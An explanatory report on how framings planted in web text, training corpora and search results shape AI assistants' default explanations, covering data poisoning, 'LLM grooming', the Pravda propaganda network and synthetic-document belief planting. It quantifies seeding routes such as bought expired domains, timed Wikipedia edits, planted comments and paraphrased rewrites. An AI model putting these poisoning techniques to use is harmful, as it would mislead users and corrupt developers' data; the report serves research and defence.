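# How framings planted in training data and search sources become AI assistants' default explanations

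## What a framing is and how an assistant acquires one

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, which has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. People ask assistants why a war began or why rents went up, and such questions rarely have only one true answer. Anyone answering them has to choose which facts to include and what to call the problem. Communication researchers call this framing. An assistant's framings come largely from text that people wrote, mostly for human readers, though some people now publish text hoping to change what assistants answer.

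### Entman's four functions

The usual definition comes from Entman's *Framing* (1993), which describes framing as selection and salience. A writer selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. In Entman's example, American news during the Cold War presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgment, and US support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not perform all four functions, and many sentences in a text perform none.

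True accounts of the same event can differ widely. In an invented example, a road bridge in the town of Aldmoor collapses during a March flood. A full engineering report would give the sequence: the flood washed gravel from under a pier, the pier tilted, the tilt overloaded an already cracked steel pin, the pin snapped, and the deck, which hung from nothing else, fell. Three newspapers each print four sentences about the collapse.

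| | Thrift | Bad design | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Nobody had inspected the bridge for nine years. | The bridge could not survive the loss of a single pin. | The river rose higher that night than on any night since 1921. |
| Cause | The council had postponed the inspection three times to save money, and a crack went unnoticed. | One pin snapped, and the deck had no second support. | Floodwater washed the gravel from under a pier, and the pier tilted. |
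| Judgment | The town's auditor has called the postponements indefensible. | Engineers gave up this layout in the 1970s because they thought it reckless. | The mayor has praised the road crews, who closed the bridge in time. |
| Remedy | The council has voted to pay for yearly inspections. | The county will add a second set of supports to two similar bridges. | The water board will install flood gauges upstream. |

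All twelve sentences are true, but a reader of only the first newspaper would blame the council, while a reader of only the third would blame nobody. Entman thought omissions could matter as much as inclusions. Here they matter more, since the weather account misleads only because it leaves out the crack.

A fact-checker can use the records to disprove a false claim such as "the council never inspected the bridge", but no record refutes the weather account. An opinion commits the writer to a verdict, such as "the council behaved disgracefully". The verdicts in the table are only reports of what the auditor, the engineers and the mayor thought, and a framing doesn't need even those. Tone is the easiest to separate from framing, because the thrift account would still be about postponed inspections if someone rewrote it in mournful prose or in officialese.

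Psychologists also use the word more narrowly, for equivalency framing, which presents the same fact in two logically equivalent phrasings. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky that Entman retells, 72% of people chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 lives for certain, but only 22% chose it when told that 400 people would die. Emphasis framing is the kind relevant to an assistant's explanations, and the Aldmoor accounts are examples of it. *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025) describes it as repeatedly highlighting some information about an issue while omitting other relevant aspects.

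Accuracy and framing can also vary independently in models' output. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news stories. For one story, the human-written summary reported a study finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had gone into South African burgers and sausages. A model's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat. Both summaries can fit the facts. In political news, about 53% of the human summaries had some interpretive slant, and nearly all the larger models, which were GPT-4 and its contemporaries, exceeded that rate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, Asghari and Nenno (2025) asked five models, also old by now, for passages from the Bible or science fiction that would evoke a given frame. About a third of the quoted passages contained invented details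 but still evoked the right frame.

Covering both sides does not remove a framing either. Entman argued that journalists who scatter a few opposing facts through a story leave its dominant frame in place, and that researchers who only count positive and negative statements miss that frame. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) applied this point to AI in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asking eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They recorded which arguments each answer asserted, which it raised only to rebut, and how many words it gave each one. All eight models leaned towards the libertarian side on social questions and the left on economic ones. The study counted only arguments on a professional debater's list of up to seven per side.

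### The default explanation

A language model builds its answer piece by piece rather than looking up a stored one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and the software draws one, so the same question can produce a different explanation each time. An assistant's default explanation is the framing that turns up most often when someone asks a neutral question many times in different words.

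To measure the default framing for Aldmoor, an investigator words the question in many ways ("Why did the Aldmoor bridge fall?", "What led to the collapse at Aldmoor?"), avoiding loaded versions like "Who let the bridge fall?", and asks each in a fresh conversation. The investigator then labels every answer by its dominant framing, using a rule fixed in advance, and divides the count for each framing by the total. If thrift is the dominant framing in 13 of 20 answers, design in 4 and weather in 3, the shares are 65%, 20% and 15%, and thrift is the default.

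Anyone who had asked only once would have had a 35% chance of seeing a framing other than the default. Two answers drawn from these shares differ in framing with probability 1 − (0.65² + 0.20² + 0.15²), or about 52%. An investigator who asked once before a press campaign and once after it would therefore see an apparent shift about half the time, even if the campaign had no effect.

If each of the twenty answers is an independent draw, the 95% confidence interval for the thrift share runs from about 43% to 82%. The sample is just about large enough to put thrift ahead of the other two, but too small to show that it accounts for most answers. With 200 answers split the same way, the interval would narrow to between 58% and 71%.

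How many repeats a study needs depends on the model and the question. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots the same prompts, built on Russian disinformation, several times. Repeated answers differed on whether to support the false claim 3–4% of the time for three of the chatbots and 17% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave almost the same survey responses across ten runs, while GPT-5.4-mini's responses varied noticeably, even at a setting that suppresses variation. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) used 190 repetitions of every prompt, after a trial with a question chosen to make answers vary.

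Rewording a question also adds variation, though often not much for factual questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1's share of correct answers fell from 76.3% on the original wordings to 73.7% on paraphrases. Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small model, declined to answer 50.1% of the originals and 58.0% of the paraphrases. Explanations can vary more than factual answers, so rewording probably affects them at least this much.

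Mixed answers are hard to count this way, because a long answer may mention thrift, design and weather. One remedy, which Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan use, is to record the share of runs that assert each argument. Those shares need not add up to 100%. This method gives up the idea of a single default, but it does show which explanation the answers leave out.

The nearest large-scale precedent, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), measures stance. It combined each of 1,000 templates from real requests for writing help ("write a blog about...") with 212 political issues and sampled five responses per prompt. It counted a default stance wherever at least half of a model's responses to the neutral prompts took the same position, from wholly in favour, through neutral, to wholly against. Each of the eight models, all from 2024, had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues; GPT-4o-mini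 had one on 180 of the 212. But a stance score would treat two essays equally hostile to AI regulation as the same, even if one objected to the cost to small firms and the other to the difficulty of enforcement. A default explanation also needs only the largest share of responses, rather than at least half, because one event can have many framings.

### Two routes into an answer

Outside text can influence an answer through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each continuation is. In pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of text in a huge corpus, much of it web pages from archives such as Common Crawl. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the real text more likely. If thousands of pages explain Aldmoor by the weather, the model becomes more likely to produce their wording and, with it, their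 explanation. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant through further training on example answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better. Web pages have less influence at this stage, but the people or models that write and rate the answers bring their own framings.

The other way an assistant can acquire a framing is through retrieval. To answer a question, the assistant searches the web, fetches some pages, and adds their text to the model's input. The model then writes its answer using that text, without any change to its weights.

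A new page can affect an assistant's answers through retrieval as soon as a search engine indexes it, sometimes within hours. To affect the model's weights, the page has to be crawled, pass the developer's filters and be used in a new round of training, a process that usually takes months. The effects of training last longer, though. Retrieval stops returning a page once it disappears or drops in the rankings, but what a model learned from the page remains for as long as the model is in service, even if every copy of the page is gone.

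The routes also differ in what a user can see. An assistant that has searched the web usually shows links, which the user can open, while nothing in an answer from the weights indicates which of the millions of pages in the training data shaped it. But the links are weaker evidence than they seem, because chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers, as Alyukov and colleagues point out. A better test is to ask the same questions with search on and then off. If thrift's share were 65% with search and 30% without, retrieved pages would account for most of its lead. The comparison is rough, because the weights also influence which searches the assistant runs and how it interprets the results.

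### Seeding, poisoning and grooming

Seeding is the placing or mass production of text that ends up in training data or search results. Some of it is deliberate. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), for example, traced articles from the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites to Common Crawl, and one contract promised "GPT framing results". Much seeding is probably a by-product of text written for other purposes. Suppose Aldmoor's press office writes a statement for voters about the record flood, forty local news sites reprint it almost word for word, and a crawler collects all forty copies. Training treats a planted page and a reprinted press release alike. Motive matters more for what anyone can do about seeding, because a search engine can block a propaganda network but can hardly block press releases.

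The vocabulary for deliberate seeding comes from computer security. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) cites papers from 2004 and 2006 on "Bayesian poisoning", in which spammers padded their messages with innocent words to confuse filters that learned from past mail. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006; its target was software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes a later attack in which spam full of ordinary words trained a filter to treat those words as signs of spam, so it began to block legitimate mail. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) shows how to craft harmful training examples for a widely used type of classifier, and measures success by the rise in its error rate. All these attacks aim to cause errors,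 but a framing need not involve one, so the idea of poisoning fits it awkwardly.

The term "LLM grooming" is much newer. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, introduced it in February 2025. Its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) applies the term to content mass-produced with malign intent for language models to absorb. The group uses that intent to distinguish grooming from the long-standing practice of tuning web pages for search engines. Grooming aims to make models more likely to reproduce "a certain narrative or worldview", and a worldview is closer to a framing than to a false claim. But outsiders usually have to infer intent, and the group acknowledges that researchers had already warned of propaganda entering models inadvertently.

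Writers disagree about how grooming relates to data poisoning. The American Sunlight Project treats grooming as similar to poisoning but more covert. Danet (2025), in *LLM Grooming*, separates them by target: poisoning corrupts datasets that developers curate, while grooming floods public sources and can work through training or retrieval. Alyukov and colleagues class grooming as a form of poisoning. Danet's distinction is the most useful for tracing framings, since a flood of pages can change search results without altering any training data.

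### What experiments count instead

Few experiments on seeded text measure framing. Most count false claims, recommended brands or cited sources, which are easier to score but are imperfect stand-ins for framing.

The study by Alyukov and colleagues shows that a count of false claims can miss a change in framing. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim in the prompt and 8% (34 answers) referred to Pravda sites. Four of those 34 used the links to back the claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda sites as part of a landscape of "conflicting reports". Such an answer may assert nothing false and it passes the main test, but it redefines the problem by turning a debunked story into an open dispute.

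Brand preferences are closer to framing, since recommending one decent product over another is not an error either. But a script can find a brand by searching for its name, and a similar search for "thrift" would miss an answer that blames thrift without using the word. Citations show which pages an assistant displayed, but little about whose explanation it adopted, because an assistant may cite a page to rebut it.

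It is also unclear which way the substitutes mislead. Framings might be easier to plant than falsehoods, because false claims have often been rebutted in print, while a true but partial account contains nothing false to rebut. But framings might also be harder to plant, because an assistant can draw on other true accounts of the same event, and a well-covered event may have thousands.

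## How planted text reaches a training corpus

Most web pages never reach a training corpus. A crawler has to find and fetch the page, software has to extract its readable text, and that text has to pass several filters. Older research on data poisoning mostly skipped these steps. Hundreds of papers assumed that an attacker could change the training data and studied the damage that would follow.

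### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could tamper with training data, both of which depend on timing.

The image dataset LAION-400M is a list of captions and web addresses for about 400 million pictures, which each user downloads afresh. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, so a stranger can buy the domain and put up different pictures. Carlini and colleagues calculated that control of 0.01% of the dataset would have cost $60 a year. They bought a few lapsed domains for each of ten such datasets, returned an error message to every visitor, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. On their own machines, they also replaced 1,000 of LAION's pictures with doctored ones, and a model trained on the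 result misclassified the target image 60% of the time.

They found no sign that anyone had actually done this. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements. The maintainers of six datasets have since published digital fingerprints of the original files, so downloaders can discard any picture that has changed.

The second opening matters more for text. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers on its live site, but it publishes a full copy twice a month, and developers train on those copies. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is live when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy permanently. The program's timetable is fairly predictable. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of edit records that well-timed changes could have got into 6.5% of the articles in an English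 copy. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Corpora in those languages tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. The researchers did not expect anyone to reach such rates in practice, because Wikipedia limits or bans accounts that edit too fast.

These estimates concern vandalism, which editors recognise and remove. An edit that drops one cause from an article about a disaster but leaves every sentence true may stay up for months, in which case its timing would hardly matter.

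An attacker can look up in advance which pages an image list or a Wikipedia snapshot will include. This is much harder for general web crawls, which supply most pretraining text. But Carlini and colleagues thought general crawls would also be harder to protect, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor who checks changes.

### From crawl to corpus

Common Crawl's archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). It excludes pages that require a login, including much of social media. Many news publishers have also asked to be excluded. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, found the BBC, the Guardian, Reuters and the Associated Press on Common Crawl's opt-out list, along with more than 900 news sites entered by a single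 trade association. Another trade body, Digital Content Next, has demanded that Common Crawl remove its members' articles from the archive, and has questioned whether it honours such requests. If Common Crawl does honour them, the crawl loses professional reporting but keeps propaganda sites, whose owners have no reason to opt out, so planted text would make up a larger share of the crawl even if nobody planted more.

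The most detailed measurements of what happens after the crawl come from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied readers' comments, which let outsiders add text to pages they do not own. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment planted on a randomly chosen page would end up in a training corpus. It multiplies three probabilities:

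P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

To estimate the first probability, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a crawl of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the other two, they replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with short planted ones, typically a question and answer of under 40 words. They ran these pages through the curation steps of Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the Olmo 3 language models. Each percentage in the table is a share of the pages that reached that stage.

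| Stage | What it removes | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Menus, navigation and other boilerplate | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | Pages from blocklisted addresses; pages of unusual length, or with too many symbols or too much repetition | 28.8% |
| Language filter | Pages that do not appear to be in English | 40.4% |
| Quality filter | Pages that score too low for their topic | 47.1% |
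| Deduplication | Repeated documents | No further loss |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages, so the estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The first factor reduces the estimate most, because few pages have comments. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the corpus is about 4%. Pages with their original comments passed the filters slightly more often, at 7.2%, but Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant.

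Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so someone who managed to comment on every page in the crawl that has comments would affect about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes. This comparison counts documents rather than words, and a 40-word comment is much less text than an encyclopedia article. The denominators also differ, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and the 0.067% is a share of the finished corpus. If curation discards other pages at roughly the rate it discards pages with comments, the surviving comments would appear in well over 0.13% of the finished corpus.

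The 3.4% is probably too high, though, because it counts every page where the software detected comments, whether or not a stranger could post there. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, about 23%, accepted them without an account. Including only those pages lowers the estimate to about 0.03%. They tested posting only on websites they had set up themselves, so the figure doesn't reflect the spam filters and moderators that a real campaign would meet. It also describes a single pipeline, and the large AI companies run their own crawlers and filters, which may be more or less strict.

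Nobody designed these filters to detect slant. A quality filter typically rewards text that resembles an encyclopedia or teaching material, and all three newspaper accounts of the Aldmoor bridge would probably pass or fail together. A blocklist can exclude a propaganda site only if somebody has listed it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda, including the Pravda network's sites, from its training data. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had done so. Ordinary filtering leaves in a lot of state-media text. The 118 million state-media articles in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) all come from the FineWeb corpora, which are filtered Common Crawl text.

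Of the filtering steps, deduplication ought to matter most for mass-produced text, but it made no difference to the planted comments, probably because it compared whole documents. The same comment under two different articles leaves two different documents. Deduplication would be more likely to catch forty near-identical copies of one press release. A near-match filter could cut them to one, while an exact-match filter might keep most of them, since each site adds its own headline or closing line. Neither filter would catch translations. The American Sunlight Project noted in its report on Pravda that outsiders do not know whether developers remove such duplicates.

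### Advertisements and rewriting

Advertisements also put strangers' text on other people's pages, and on far more pages than comments do. Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on advertisements and found that essentially none of their text reaches Common Crawl, which saves each page as the server sends it, without running its scripts. Ad networks use scripts to fill their slots. Of more than a million ad slots in the archived pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement.

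A crawler that runs scripts would collect hardly any more advertising text. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, 75.9% of the ad units turned into frames whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's text. Another 5.6% held ordinary text, but it consisted of topic suggestions generated by Google and stray code, none of it written by advertisers. The study covered only ads that automated exchanges place. It left out sponsored articles, which publishers run alongside their own and a crawler can fetch like any other article.

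Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test the effect on planted text, Graf and colleagues took pages that had already passed every filter and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of the documents, and instructions repeated word for word in 1.0%. But claims that one company was better than its rival (Citroën than Renault, for example) survived in 65.3%. If every page went through this step, the 0.13% would fall to about 0.09%.

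Rewriting therefore removes odd wording much more reliably than it removes meaning. Graf and colleagues did not test framings, but many would probably survive. A model paraphrasing the weather account of Aldmoor is unlikely to add the cracked pin that the account leaves out. Encyclopedias avoid loaded words like "reckless", so the model might tone them down. A framing that depends on moral judgment could then lose more than one that depends on the choice of facts.

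The surviving text may not change a model's behaviour. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on such claims, and the effect was clear in the base models but much weaker after post-training.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to fill training corpora with propaganda is the Pravda network. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes at least 193 linked websites. The oldest date from 2013 and carried mostly harmless local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the operators added sites for individual Ukrainian cities. In June 2023 they started five more for readers in Western countries, with names such as pravda-fr and pravda-en. VIGINUM linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The European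 Union sanctioned the company and its founder in July 2025.

The sites use software to copy posts from Russian news agencies, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites, and to translate them where necessary. They publish no reporting of their own. Nobody seems to check the results. One French article turned the name of Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, into "the Column". The articles contain false claims, and they consistently frame the invasion as justified and Ukraine's leaders as corrupt or incompetent.

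CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks the Pravda network, had collected 15,046,455 of its articles by 28 October 2026, according to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026). They came from 88 websites in 47 languages, and 2.4 million of them were on the English-language hub. Exposure and sanctions have not stopped the network, which published 6.8 million articles in 2025 and was recently adding about 18,000 a day.

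Many accounts instead give a figure of 3.6 million articles for 2024. The American Sunlight Project produced this estimate by counting the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours in early 2025 and scaling the average up to 97 sites and a full year. The figure is therefore a rough annual rate for early 2025 rather than a count for 2024, and the group thought it was too low because the sample had missed some of the busiest sites. CheckFirst's totals imply only about 3 million articles for the whole period from June 2023 to the end of 2024. CheckFirst removed suspected duplicates, which may explain part of the difference.

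Few people seem to read these sites. The five Western ones averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, according to VIGINUM. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) reports only 955 unique visitors a month for pravda-en.com, for which VIGINUM counted 36,700 visits. Unique visitors and visits are different measures, and by then the operators had begun redirecting visitors from the old addresses to new ones under news-pravda.com, so the later figure probably understates the English audience. Even the higher figure is very low for sites that publish hundreds of articles a day.

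The mismatch between output and readership is the main reason to think the network targets machines. The American Sunlight Project added that the sites are unpleasant for people to use, with no search function, unreliable scrolling and overlapping pictures, and that the network's Western arm dates from 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. The timing is weak evidence, because VIGINUM found the same copying operation at work in Ukraine in 2022 and traced its earliest sites back to 2013. Bad design may only mean that the operators spend little on it. The American Sunlight Project itself listed two other possible motives, both compatible with the first: to saturate the web so that people come across the stories somewhere, and to make the stories more believable by having several apparent sources repeat them.

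VIGINUM observed that the French site did not rank highly for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but came top of Google's results for some narrow queries about current events. Those rankings would help both human readers and assistants that search the web find the site, so they are consistent with either being the intended audience.

Pravda content might also enter a corpus indirectly, through Wikipedia. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Of these, 922 were on the Russian Wikipedia, 580 on the Ukrainian and only 133 on the English. A model trained on such a page would learn the sentence that the link supports, in the Wikipedia editor's words, rather than the Pravda article. Most of the links led to crimea-news.com, one of the older regional sites, and many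 supported biographies or chronologies. The links show that Wikipedia editors used the network as a source, but the count doesn't separate links that support slanted sentences from links that support correct dates.

### Looking for propaganda in Common Crawl

The first direct evidence about the crawling stage came in April 2026 from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which searched Common Crawl for articles from the English-language Pravda site. The whole archive contained 37 of them in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's settings, which give crawlers a directory of its pages, and partly to Common Crawl's software, which had come to rate the site as more valuable.

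The 40,000 archived articles would make up only 0.002% of a single monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages, and they are a small part of what the site has published. But their share of the whole web is a poor guide to their influence on a particular question, because a few hundred articles could be most of what exists on a subject that few other outlets cover. DFRLab predicted, without measuring the effect, that the archived articles "will almost certainly skew" future models on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy.

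It did test whether the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had absorbed other propaganda from the same archive. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. A model that reproduces several paragraphs of specific wording has almost certainly trained on that text, perhaps many times.

In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article promoting the false claim that the US had biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year. When given the opening, Llama completed the article almost word for word.

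Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, had far more pages in the archive. Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 pages from the operation's site "Reliable Russian News" during 2023, but the researchers could not get Llama to reproduce any of that text. They took this as evidence that Meta's data curation can keep archived text out of training. Curation may well have excluded these pages, but a model does not memorise everything it trains on, and it is much less likely to memorise an article that appears once in its training data than one that appears 17 times. The Doppelgänger pages could therefore have been in the training data even though the test detected none of their wording.

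Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media content through sites resembling independent news outlets, failed at an earlier stage. Common Crawl had indexed many of its sites, but the pages that DFRLab checked contained no articles. The sites load their text by script after the page opens, so the crawler saved the pages without it. Anyone who counted only the archived addresses would have wrongly concluded that the articles had been captured.

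The same sites also host paid press releases, whose text is in the page from the start, and some of those did reach the model. Llama reproduced almost verbatim a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about its documentary on the Iraq War. It also correctly gave the phone numbers and web addresses that some companies had listed in their announcements. The CGTN release also ran on PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so the model may have learned it through ordinary publicity rather than from the disguised news sites.

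Even the RT result provides little evidence about default explanations. A base model that can complete an RT article from its first sentence has stored the text, but someone who asks an assistant a neutral question about laboratories in Ukraine does not supply that sentence. The answer depends on all the other training text on the subject and on the model's post-training. Only a comparison with a model trained without the article could show whether the article shifted that answer.

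The evidence for Pravda covers even less of the path into a training corpus. DFRLab could not usefully run its memorisation test on the network's articles because most of them are newer than Llama's training data, which ends in December 2023. It also did not run the archived articles through a pipeline like Dolma 3's to see how many would survive.

Some published claims go well beyond this. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's March 2025 incident entry, *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, states as fact that Pravda's content ends up in the training data of the major chatbots. It relies on an audit by the company NewsGuard in which chatbots repeated the network's false claims, but such repetition can come from a web search as easily as from training. The dates also count against training on Common Crawl as the main explanation, because it had archived only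 37 of the English site's articles by November 2024, according to DFRLab. Developers with their own crawlers may have collected more, and DFRLab's count did not cover the network's sites in other languages.

Even with better access to training data, it would be hard to isolate Pravda's influence on a model. Pravda copies everything it publishes, so a model that repeats one of its stories may have learned it from TASS, RT or a Telegram post quoted on another site. To measure the network's own contribution, a developer would have to train one model with the Pravda pages and another without them, leaving the original articles in both corpora. No one has published such an experiment, and Pravda's effect on the weights of any model remains largely untested.

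## How a model learns a framing from text

A model picks up a framing through many small adjustments to its weights, each making the tokens (words or parts of words) of some page slightly more probable. Training never labels one explanation of an event as the right one.

### Repeated wording

Suppose a model has read 300 articles about the Aldmoor bridge. Of these, 150 blame budget cuts, 90 blame bad design and 60 blame the flood, and the model's predictions match those proportions. After the words "The Aldmoor bridge collapsed because of", it gives "budget cuts" a probability of 50%, "bad design" 30% and "the flood" 20%. (A real model would also spread some probability over thousands of other continuations.)

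Each continuation has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. When the next article continues with "the flood", training raises the flood's score by η(1 − p), where p is the probability the model had given it. It lowers each other score by η times that continuation's own probability. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.5, which is far larger than in real training, three copies of the press office's statement have this effect:

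| Copies read | The flood | Budget cuts | Bad design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 32% | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| 3 | 54% | 26% | 20% |

The flood's score changes by less with each copy (0.40, then 0.34, then 0.28) because the model predicts the wording better each time.

The flood's lead would not last, because the model also keeps training on articles that blame the council or the design. If a share q of the articles blame the flood, the flood's score changes by η(q − p) per article on average, which is zero when p equals q. The probabilities therefore settle near the proportions in the text. Forty reprints of the statement would bring the flood to 100 articles out of 340, or 29%, against 44% for budget cuts. The press office would need 91 reprints to put the flood ahead.

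Small real models seem to follow this rule roughly. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) further trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion weights on text about 52 general-knowledge questions. Part of the text gave the right answer and the rest a plausible wrong one, such as that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. When a tenth of the text was wrong, 5–9% of the models' answers repeated the error, rising to 27–33% when half the text was wrong and to more than 55% when nine-tenths or all of it was. Another 25–35% of answers matched neither version. If those are excluded, the planted answer makes up roughly 7–14% of answers when a tenth of the text was wrong and 36–51% when half was, not far from its share of the text.

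These are shares of the text about the tested questions, not of a whole corpus. To put one framing in half of all the text on a famous war, someone would have to produce as much text as everyone else has written about it.

The models' preferences also hardly moved for long stretches of training, then switched quickly to the wrong answers. When all the text was wrong, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or 100,000 tokens. Scoring may account for part of this pattern, because Churina and colleagues counted a question as flipped once the wrong answer became more probable than the right one, so even a slow drift would look sudden when it crossed that line. A default explanation can also change suddenly after a slow drift. The flood's share could climb from 20% to 38% with budget cuts still the default, and a few more articles would then change it.

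### Why varied documents teach more than copies

The example above covers only one sentence opening, but people ask about an event in many ways. Training can fit forty identical copies of the press statement by making one sequence of words more likely. Someone who asks "Could anyone have prevented the Aldmoor collapse?" does not supply the start of that sequence, so the model may answer from other text.

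Forty separately written documents, such as an insurance report, a forum reply and a school worksheet, share few phrases. An adjustment that fits the worksheet's wording therefore doesn't improve the model's predictions for the insurance report, but one that makes the flood a more probable cause in any context improves predictions for all forty, so it accumulates over training. This happens only if the documents give the same cause, because if half of them name the council instead, the two sets of adjustments counteract each other.

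Several experiments on how models learn facts support this account. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, question-and-answer pairs and implications of the same fact. On new questions, the models that had seen only the repeated sentence were less accurate, though often approximately right. *Facts in Stats* (2025) found that models trained on facts in too few kinds of context did worse in unfamiliar contexts.

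In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating the same text helped up to about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. Paraphrases extended the gains to about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion weights, and they slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. When each training step covered more text, plain copies became nearly as good as paraphrases, although paraphrasing kept an advantage for facts in some settings. Five versions may be enough, according to experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li cited in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), though that paper itself used 200–300 short documents for each invented entity to imitate natural text.

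This suggests that forty reprints of a press release seed a framing less effectively than forty rewrites. Producing that many rewrites used to take many writers, but a language model can now do it cheaply.

### Synthetic documents and belief depth

*Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough study of planted documents. They used synthetic document finetuning, which means further training a finished model on many generated documents that all take some claim for granted. They wanted to help safety researchers change what a model treats as true, but the method is also a concentrated form of seeding.

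For each false claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, thought up specific examples of each, wrote them and revised them once. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper generator. They then added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the combined set.

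Including ordinary pages in the training data made the model less likely to mention the planted claim in answers to distantly related questions, and putting a marker at the head of each planted document reduced this further. Such mentions matter because Entman defines framing partly by how noticeable a piece of information is. Training on many documents about one narrow subject can make the model bring up that subject more often, as well as change what it says about it.

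Slocum and colleagues planted 24 claims in four groups. The first group concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. The second gave false but conceivable accounts of earlier events. The third consisted of technical errors that sound right, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The last contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square.

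The study defines belief by behaviour, so a model believes a planted claim to the extent that it treats the claim like something it learned in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues tested this in three ways.

- **Generality.** A model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether the answers fitted the false claim or the true one.
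- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** Simple classifiers, called probes, read the numbers that the model computes while processing a sentence. The researchers trained the probes to separate true statements from false ones, then applied them to the planted claims.

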